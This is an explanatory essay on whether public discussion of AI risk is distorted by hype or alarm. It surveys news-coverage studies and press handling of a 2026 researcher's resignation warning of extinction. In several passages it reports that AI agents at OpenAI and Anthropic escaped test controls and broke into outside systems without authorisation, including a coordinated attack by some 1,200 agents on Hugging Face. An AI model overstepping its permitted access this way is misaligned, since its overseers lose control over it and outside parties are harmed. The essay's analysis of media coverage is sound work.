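# Can civil society, researchers and journalists reduce distortion in public discussion of AI risk?

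## What counts as distortion in public talk about AI risk, and who shapes that talk?

Public discussion of AI risk is what people say, outside specialist circles, about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or could do. It includes news reports, broadcast interviews, company announcements, open letters and social media posts. Some of it concerns harm already under way, such as discrimination by automated systems, lost jobs and the energy that data centres consume. Some concerns future systems that might escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. That fear is older than the technology. As Philip Ball recounts in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, factory-made workers wiped out humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, decades before John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 conference. The fear became a regular news topic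 after the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

Some critics say public discussion of AI risk exaggerates what AI can do, some say it exaggerates the danger, and others say it plays down a real danger. All of them are complaining about distortion, meaning a gap in either direction between what public discussion conveys and what the evidence and the range of expert judgement support. By this definition, a warning is not a distortion merely because it frightens people, and a reassuring article can distort as badly as a sensational one.

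The evidence also changes. In 2023, a news report that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their makers' control and broken into another company would have been false. In July 2026, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, OpenAI reported that its own agents had done this, hacking the website of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### Hype, alarm, criti-hype and p(doom)

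Hype is a claim about what AI can do, or soon will do, that goes beyond the evidence. In *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype*, Duarte (2024) distinguishes it from excitement, which she thinks is useful to inventors. Her organisation, the British non-profit We and AI, objects to exaggeration that misrepresents how well the technology performs. One example of hype is Elon Musk's forecast, reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *How to study the phenomenon of tech hype*, that AI would be smarter than any human by the following year at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. Musk hedged with "might" and "probably", but he named no test of "smarter", and no current evidence supports such a definite date for AI surpassing all of humanity.

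Distortion can also take the form of alarm, meaning claims about danger from AI that go beyond the evidence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, quotes an example in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*: "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" Even researchers who expect extinction fear a system that pursues some unintended goal and treats people as an obstacle to it, not evil robots.

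Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism or warning that takes a technology's advertised power for granted and so helps to advertise it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes Vinsel's description of critics who take start-ups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". Richard Seymour applies the word to the extinction debate in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). One of his examples is the claim, which he attributes to early OpenAI investors like Musk, that climate change is bad but won't kill everyone, whereas AI could. Anyone who makes this claim assumes that the company will build something powerful, and so gives investors a reason to fund it. A warning can promote a technology in this way and still be true.

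The last term, p(doom), is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put his above 10 per cent for the next decade. Published figures run from zero (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.9 per cent or more (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). They are hard to compare because people define "doom" differently and have different periods in mind. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls them guesswork made to look like mathematics by a percentage sign.

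### Who takes part, and what attention brings them

Attention brings AI companies investment. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, argues that the trillions flowing into AI both require hype and cause it. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender joked that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". The big American developers also want less regulation, or else a hand in writing it, according to a Reuters assessment cited in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

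Frightening publicity can also hurt AI companies. Big Technology's writer points out that warnings from Anthropic's researchers led American politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, so the warnings would have been very bad marketing if that was their purpose. Staff who speak out also have their own interests, such as podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, which may differ from their employer's. The same writer adds, fairly, that these rewards do not invalidate what the staff say.

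Academic researchers gain standing and money. In the passage that Belshaw reproduces, Vinsel complains that since the 1990s universities have won large grants to study the social side of one "emerging technology" after another, and that many of the recipients repeated the promoters' boldest claims in order to worry about them. Some academics also want to warn people, and make sacrifices to do so freely. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more openly about AI's dangers.

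Two kinds of campaigning organisation compete for attention in public discussion of AI risk. Safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, work on catastrophic risks from advanced systems, and public attention brings them recruits, donors and a place on governments' agendas. Groups concerned with present harms, such as We and AI and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, want scrutiny of systems already in use. Many of them think talk of extinction directly detracts from that scrutiny. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warns that regulators who build rules around "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments to confront the risk of extinction while they deal with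 malicious use and misinformation, rather than choose between them.

Journalists have a commercial incentive to write frightening stories about AI, because such stories can attract readers. Weiss-Blatt collected two examples. Microsoft's chief technology officer described the *New York Times* account of an unsettling conversation with the Bing chatbot as one of the paper's most-read stories ever. A *Guardian* writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion. These anecdotes about successful pieces don't show that alarming articles usually do better. Journalists also have motives other than money. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that a reporter who congratulates a company holds nobody to account.

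Online platforms earn money from the time users spend on them, and Belshaw observes that their algorithms leave little room for anything that is neither amazing nor terrible. Platforms also let sources reach the public without going through a newsroom. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he posted his warning of extinction on X himself, and Ball traces the press debate that followed to his resignation.

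### Three rival diagnoses

Gebru, Bender and the journalist Karen Hao argue that coverage repeats the industry's hype. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses technology leaders of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks the claims of existential risk are overblown and sees "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. On who counts as an expert, Bender told Ball that company insiders are too readily believed whether they promise paradise or ruin, while critics end up in the "sceptics box". In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".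 Hao thinks the claims come from belief as well as salesmanship. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), she speaks of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley and says that artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most intellectual work, is not a scientifically grounded idea.

They want reporters to be more independent of the industry by checking companies' promises, consulting what their own papers printed in earlier booms, and drawing on other kinds of expertise. Research supports this camp on who gets quoted. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen weighed Gebru's account against Weiss-Blatt's and found Gebru largely right, though most of the studies he had were older than ChatGPT. The camp's argument is weaker on whether the people quoted are right.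 About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. They were unreliable but also capable, and that combination worries safety researchers.

Weiss-Blatt sees public talk about AI risk as a panic. She argues that people hear that AI will either save everyone or kill everyone, and hear the second far more often. She blames commercial incentives and two overlapping movements: rationality, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, whose members try to direct charitable money to where it does most good. In her account, a few very rich donors funded hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk, and reporters quote those organisations without mentioning the funding. She asks newsrooms to report who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for it. She also asks them to describe what AI can and cannot do, stop writing as if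 software had wishes, and quote balanced voices alongside the loudest ones.

Disclosure of that kind would help readers judge motives, but not whether a forecast is sound. Reporters could put the same questions to companies, universities and critics of the industry. Gebru and Weiss-Blatt dislike many of the same headlines, and the technology journalist Karl Bode combines their complaints in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), which blames the industry for talking the press into "doomsday gibberish". But Gebru expects the talk of doom to help companies escape the law, while Weiss-Blatt expects it to produce laws that stop them from building.

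Many safety researchers think the public hears too little about the danger. The best-known expression of their view is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories call for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed one sentence in place of a long letter so that people who disagreed about much else could sign. More than a hundred professors of AI signed, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

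The Center explained in a short preamble that people find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most serious risks, and that the list of names would show how many others shared those concerns. In a forum post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming like cranks.

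The statement's brevity attracted signatures, but it also limits what anyone can infer from them. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism and proposed no policy. It is good evidence that many leading researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is. A survey from the same year by AI Impacts, a research project, helps a little. AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, and a mean of 14.4 per cent, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years.

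Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private, a charge that no survey can settle. If he is right, reporters who rely on official statements will understate the worry inside the companies. The remedy on this view is to hear out the worried researchers, press insiders on what they believe, and treat incidents as evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that there will be another "clear warning shot before it's too late". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, answers that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, and that the predictions of extinction lack the detail for that.

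An editor cannot follow all this advice at once. Quoting company staff less would please Bender but would also leave out Coxon and Hubinger. Giving safety researchers more room would please the signatories, but Weiss-Blatt would see it as more panic and Gebru as more advertising. All the camps could agree that anyone who makes a claim about AI should have to show what supports it.

### From a claim to a belief

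Distortion can enter when a source makes a claim, when a newsroom turns it into a story, and when a reader or viewer forms a belief. Ball describes a case in which the first two stages are easy to see. On 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". This was a judgement about a figure that other experts reject. In Ball's account, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." when she might have asked a question, such as how Hubinger had arrived at the number. Nobody recorded what viewers took away, but some may have concluded that scientists had measured the risk, and others that Hinton was exaggerating.

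Reformers can improve one stage of public communication without improving the next. A university may issue a careful press release, and a picture editor may still put a still from *The Terminator* above the story. Training might have taught a presenter to ask Hinton the missing question, but viewers might still have remembered only the 10 per cent. A trial that finds better press releases therefore doesn't show that journalism improved, and a study that finds better journalism doesn't show what the audience learned. Some claims also reach the public without journalists. Most people who saw Coxon's post on X did not need a journalist to show it to them, so better journalism would not have changed what they read there.

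## How distorted is news coverage of AI risk?

Studies that counted AI news stories up to late 2024 don't support the complaint that the coverage is mostly alarm, and they only partly support the complaint that it is mostly hype. They can't show how distorted the coverage was, because the researchers recorded tone and topic rather than accuracy. In September 2026, a resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of stories about human extinction. Comparing those stories with the statements behind them reveals errors in both directions, including some made by critics of the coverage.

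### What researchers have counted

Most research on news coverage of AI is content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of news items by fixed rules and count the results. In *Media representations of artificial intelligence* (2023), Brause, Zeng, Schäfer and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that journalists had mostly written about AI positively and as an economic story. Because the review came out in 2023, it relied on research from before ChatGPT.

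Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Each article had AI as a main subject and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 points, such as which benefits and costs the journalist mentioned and whether the article dealt mainly with the past, the present or the future. To check consistency, the students coded a subset separately, and their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

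Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied from three newspapers, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 per cent. Few articles contained grandiose promises, and these usually took up only a sentence or two connected with someone developing the product. Journalists wrote more often about disappointment, as when the *Times* looked back at the grand promises IBM had made for its Watson system. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the newspapers had treated AI as an everyday technology with costs and benefits in the present. They contrast this with an earlier study by Chubb, Reed and Cowling, in which AI experts felt that the public heard too few stories about ordinary AI.

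João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they too doubt that journalists have systematically hyped AI. They found a recurring story in which AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is open, and governments, companies, experts and citizens fight over that course. They call this a "mediated technological drama" because journalists take part in the drama as well as reporting it. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit interpret how the story is told and give no percentages to compare with those of Vicsek and colleagues.

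In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined which harms of AI journalists report. They collected 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories. About half of those articles (50.6 per cent) covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or the loss of control over AI, came up in 7.2 per cent of them, which is less than 3 per cent of all the articles collected.

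Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risks a little more often than outlets on the left (9.1 against 6.8 per cent), but GPT-4o's labels were too unreliable to support a firm conclusion from a gap that small. When Allaham and colleagues compared those labels with their own on 1,060 examples, GPT-4o scored 0.60 out of 1, and about one label in seven was plainly wrong. They kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the examples they had identified themselves.

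*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, narrowed the sample to 12,385 articles about harm from six countries. It used the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. In the United States, right-wing outlets gave most attention to malicious use (43.1 per cent) and less attention than any other group to economic, social and environmental harm (25.7 per cent). Outlets with opposite politics could also raise opposite concerns within the same category. Under malicious use, right-wing outlets worried that the government would "make AI woke", and left-wing outlets worried that AI would promote the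 far right.

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies cover different periods. Vicsek and colleagues' sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out. They also counted AI articles in the same three newspapers from 2010 to 2024 and found that the number peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023, so the year they sampled was one of lower coverage. Studies of coverage after ChatGPT also disagree. Vicsek and colleagues report that some researchers found journalists stressed risks more than before, while Karanouh (2023) found that positive coverage still dominated. Because so many articles appeared, most of these researchers looked only at headlines or parts of articles.

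The choice of outlets can reverse a study's result. The *Wall Street Journal* supplied 100 of Vicsek and colleagues' 208 articles, and benefits were dominant in 58 per cent of those 100. Recalculated without the *Journal*, costs were dominant in 46 per cent of articles and benefits in 34 per cent, so the study would have found more negative coverage than positive. Allaham and colleagues lost about three quarters of the articles in their larger study and more than four fifths in the smaller one, mainly to paywalls and dead links. Their results therefore describe free news sites better than they describe newspapers that charge readers, such as the three that Vicsek and colleagues chose.

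The researchers also counted different things. Suppose a journalist writes an admiring article about an AI system that reads hospital scans and mentions patients' privacy near the end. Vicsek and colleagues would classify it as mainly about benefits. Allaham and colleagues would count it as an article about legal risk, just as they would an exposé of a data leak. They discarded articles that reported no harm, so they can rank the harms but cannot tell whether AI news as a whole is gloomy.

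The two studies' categories are also hard to compare. The larger study, by Allaham and colleagues, has a separate category for existential risk. The smaller one puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which accounted for 20 per cent of the American articles. That heading also covers chatbots with weak safeguards, so the share of articles about extinction was much lower than 20 per cent. The studies don't independently confirm each other, because they cover the same months and draw on the same news database.

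### Why a count of tone can't show distortion

Coders can record an article's tone without knowing what the evidence supported, so tone alone doesn't measure distortion. The *Times* article about Watson was negative, but if IBM's system had fallen short, it was also accurate.

A count of tone can leave out how likely journalists say a benefit or cost is. In Vicsek and colleagues' study, the students recorded a benefit or a cost whether the journalist presented it as possible or as certain, unless the journalist called it unlikely. That rule is sensible for a study of tone, but it misses the difference between "could" and "will", and that difference is most of what readers need to know from an article about extinction.

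A cautious tone can also mislead. In 2021 and 2022 the three newspapers often stressed AI's limits, and some journalists wrote of small steps rather than a revolution. Vicsek and colleagues note that this may lead readers to expect a future much like the present. ChatGPT appeared within months. Whether the newspapers understated AI depends on what the evidence supported at the time, which nobody coded for. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Yascha Mounk complains that far too much of the coverage in outlets from the *New York Times* to NPR still plays AI down. He mocks a writer who dismissed ChatGPT and admitted that she had never used it.

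Some distortions don't depend on an article's tone. Magalhães objects that journalists served the interests of the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, which enthusiastic and fearful articles can do equally easily. Omissions are even harder to count, because researchers who code published articles will miss the stories that nobody wrote. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters cover each new product and rarely go back to find out whether it worked or whether people used it.

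Allaham and colleagues came closest to checking the news against an outside standard, by comparing it with the research behind the MIT catalogue. Misinformation ranked seventh among the risks in the research papers and higher in the news. The comparison can show that priorities differ but not whose are right, because the number of papers that mention a risk doesn't measure how likely or serious it is.

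A better test would check each claim separately. If a journalist reports that a system did something, a coder can check whether it did. A coder can't check whether a forecast is right before its date, but can check whether the story accurately reports the predicted event, the period and any conditions, and whether it mentions how far other experts agree. Coders can apply this test to coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation, at least story by story.

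### September 2026

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which developers train a model on huge quantities of text, images and code. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

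Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control. Stanciuc (2026) had reported both men's statements by 07:33 GMT on 9 September, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* for the technology site The Next Web.

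Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the thread got over 110 million views that week. By 13 September it had 169 million, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. One person can view a post more than once, so these figures don't show how many people saw the thread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, mistakenly described the views as "over 100 million accounts".

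Television producers hurried to book Coxon. He told Bret Baier of Fox News that there was strong evidence nobody knew how to control very intelligent systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News media column. He also appeared with Ari Melber on MS NOW. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hinton gave his *Newsnight* interview on 9 September.

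Politicians joined in within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", the independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty. But President Trump said his only concern about AI was losing to China. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that China dismissed the American executives' worries as "fearmongering", and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

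### What was new, and what was not

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same argument in a 2014 book, which Coxon read at school. Hinton had estimated the danger at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk at as much as 20 per cent. Staff had also resigned with similar warnings before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, by Lichtenberg's account, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development.

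Coxon had an audience many times larger, and colleagues publicly agreed with him. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, supported his account, and Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg described Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but the *Hindustan Times* reported that he had left in late August for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The political response was also quicker than before and came from both American parties.

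Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. The first is that many Americans had already turned against the industry because of its data centres. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict new ones. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and then repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

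Coxon told the *Hindustan Times* that he made the decision alone, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Those people quickly spread his statements. They included researchers at non-profits that have long worried about catastrophe, some of whose funders have links to effective altruism. Supporters of faster AI development describe the affair as a plot to win regulation that would suit the biggest companies. Coordinated publicity can explain some of the statements' reach, but it doesn't show that Coxon was insincere, and much of the reach may have come from journalists watching one another. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* told Straight Arrow that reporters "swarm" because a subject that fills their own timelines seems to be what everyone is discussing.

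### How the claims changed on the way

Hubinger's estimate lost details as others repeated it. It covered the next ten years, but paddo's summary gave it as "over 10% this decade", which cuts the period by more than half and probably blends his forecast with Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade. Hubinger also said that he considered the risk from current models low and feared a superintelligence that might emerge when AI systems improve themselves. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026), in the Czech trade press, kept that qualification. Without it, a reader could easily think that today's chatbots have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

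Journalists also disagreed about which event the numbers referred to. Axios reported Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of "human extinction", while Lichtenberg reported it as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe". Axios put the figure next to one Amodei had given it in 2025, a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Amodei later said on CNN that the chance of things going wrong was not so high. A reporter who had both of his statements could have asked whether he had changed his mind or was talking about two different outcomes.

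The critics made similar mistakes in the other direction. Bode, the technology journalist, says that Coxon believes software "has gone sentient", but Coxon doesn't claim this in his thread. He predicts that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, transform whole fields of work, and gain real power and resources, none of which would require sentience. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, tells readers that they have "probably heard we might just have 10 years left", which turns a chance of more than one in ten into a deadline.

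Others dismissed the danger for reasons that don't justify dismissing it. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column in TechCentral.ie, grants that Coxon is sincere but argues that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind and cannot decide anything. Yet the column also describes the Hugging Face attack as extremely bad, and agents that get round controls are dangerous whether or not we call what they do "deciding". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) claims there is no evidence that AI systems improve themselves. But Axios reported in the week of the resignation that AI had become much better at speeding up AI research over the past year. That falls short of a runaway process, but it is evidence on the question.

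### Who added evidence or dissent

Some newsrooms simply passed on Coxon's thread. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reprinted almost all of it under a headline about a "blood-curdling" confession. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian story that credits another outlet, put the prospect of everyone's death by 2030 in the headline and gave most of its space to Coxon's words. Both articles quoted him accurately, but neither included another expert's view, so readers couldn't tell from them whether most researchers agreed.

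Other journalists gave readers more context. According to Computertrends, The Next Web cautioned that Hubinger's number was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many researchers put the risk far lower or at zero. Axios explained that researchers often use a figure like 10 per cent to express deep uncertainty, whereas most people interpret it like the odds of a plane crash. It also listed earlier estimates, showing that Hubinger's was not new. But it quoted only worried experts, which gave a one-sided impression of the field. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real. This gave readers both views, but not a sense of how many experts hold each.

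*Scientific American* did the most to check the warnings against events. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, published on 11 September, three days after the thread, Hall described the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and asked computer security professionals about them. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents" that better security practice could address. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried, because thousands of agents working together could eventually find a way in.

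Hall told readers that both companies, along with Anthropic, had signed an open letter on cyberdefence that OpenAI released. Both are also in the security business, so they would naturally see a security problem. Their testimony helps readers understand what happened, but it doesn't settle whether Hubinger's 10 per cent is reasonable, because neither claimed to know.

### The dispute over the coverage

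The science writer Philip Ball's main objection is to journalists' deference. He wrote in *Prospect* that they assumed the people who build AI must know best, and that he had seen "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from. Ball (2026) went further on 14 September in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI because most of their predictions have been wrong. Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in the *Irish Times* on 22 September, that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

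Two days later Bode accused the press of printing a story without evidence. He pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and singled out the *New York Times* for telling listeners that Coxon was a brave whistleblower whose "rebellion" would "change everything". Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower, since he disclosed no company secrets. Jones says that journalists "parrot the round numbers" and seldom ask what supports them. Most of the critics also think that the extinction story distracts the public from harm that AI does now. That is a claim about audiences and needs separate evidence.

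Parts of this case are sound. In his thread, Coxon gave his impression of rapid progress, referred to the Hugging Face attack and said what his colleagues believe. He didn't explain how AI would kill everyone, and journalists who treated the thread as a finding gave it more authority than it had. Four months is a short time to work at one company, but Bode leaves out Coxon's earlier years at OpenAI.

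Ball's argument about insiders is weaker. Company researchers have interests to protect and a poor record of prediction, but they see systems before the public does, and they err in both directions. Coxon told the *Hindustan Times* that models had improved at mathematics much faster than he expected. Linehan's complaint is fair, but some of the answers readers want don't exist. For example, reporters can't give an agreed probability of extinction because experts haven't settled on one.

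Defenders of the coverage can reply that journalists truthfully reported what senior people at these companies believe. Those people had stated their views for years, signed the July letter expressing them and repeated them in September, when their employer's stock-market flotation was weeks away. Some observers read Hubinger's post as calculated marketing because of the timing, while others thought it a public-relations disaster. Either way, it is news if the people who build a technology think it may kill everyone, even if they are mistaken. Much of the coverage said that they believe this, which is accurate.

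The warnings also followed real incidents in which models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems without authorisation during security tests. The companies disclosed the break-ins themselves, and Coxon said that such incidents helped push him to speak out. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of agents in particular circumstances, but much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. That would require a further argument about how a break-in could lead to everyone's death, and few of the stories include one.

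Anthropic's account of its incidents changed during the same period, and Hall was one of the journalists who noticed. In July the company said the incidents were failures of operations more than of alignment, because staff had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. In the week Coxon resigned, after finding another case, it said that biased reasoning and recklessness had led the models to use the access staff had left open. That revision is more useful for judging whether Coxon's alarm was reasonable than his report of what his colleagues fear.

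## What would balanced coverage look like when experts disagree?

Journalists mean at least three things by balance. Some mean giving each side equal space, however many people are on it. Others mean giving each view space in proportion to its support among experts. A reporter can also aim for fidelity to the evidence, ignoring head counts and telling the audience what researchers have and haven't shown.

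On a settled question, giving views space in proportion to their expert support leads to much the same story as following the evidence, because most experts have followed the evidence. The chance that AI will wipe out humanity isn't settled. Researchers' estimates range from zero to 100 per cent, and nobody can run a test to decide between them. So a reporter has to choose which kind of balance to aim for, and may need to choose differently for different claims in the same story.

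### Equal room and the climate

Giving opposing views equal room is a mistake when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. This mistake is known as false balance, and the best-known case is climate change. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times*, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. It concluded that accepted professional habits, above all the habit of balance, had led the papers to draw public discussion away from what scientists were saying. Maxwell Boykoff said in a statement carried by ScienceBlog that the newspapers played down what scientists knew about the human role in warming "by giving equal time to opposing views".

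The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the paper confused scientific findings with judgments about what to do. This is a good objection. Climate scientists can say whether people are warming the planet, but whether governments should impose mandatory emissions cuts at once also depends on costs and values. On that question, a reporter may have good reason to give opponents equal room.

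The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist presents the dispute and says how much evidence and how many experts support each side. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR both recommend something similar. The remedy depends on audiences using this information, and Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether they do.

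Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave participants a table showing how many experts on a panel were for, against or undecided. The panels were real groups of film critics judging films and economists judging statements about the economy. The control group saw only the table. Another group also saw two short comments, one from an expert on each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments. He then asked participants what the experts thought, not what they thought themselves. Participants could have ignored the comments, since the table gave them the full count.

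In Koehler's study, people who read the comments were worse at telling issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were split. They also saw less agreement overall, and on the high-consensus issues they were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reported that readers of the comments were about one third less likely to believe there was a consensus. Koehler used tables and snippets rather than news stories, so the size of the effect in a newspaper could differ.

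Megan Imundo and David Rapp ran a similar test on climate change. Northwestern University (2022) reported that they found "both sides" coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. The effect was the same whoever voiced the contrarian view. The university also reported that participants gave the contrarians less weight after reading a statement that stressed how widely experts agree. Koehler's result suggests that such a statement will reduce the damage but not undo it, so an editor should also ask whether the story needs the dissenting quotation.

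### Why the climate remedy doesn't transfer

Climate reporters can write that about 97 per cent of scientific papers on the question support human-caused warming, but reporters covering AI can't cite a similar consensus about extinction. Nor are AI researchers divided into two camps, at least not in the way a studio debate implies. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. In a later survey of 2,352 AI scientists, Bao and colleagues classed 41 per cent as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21 per cent of the public.

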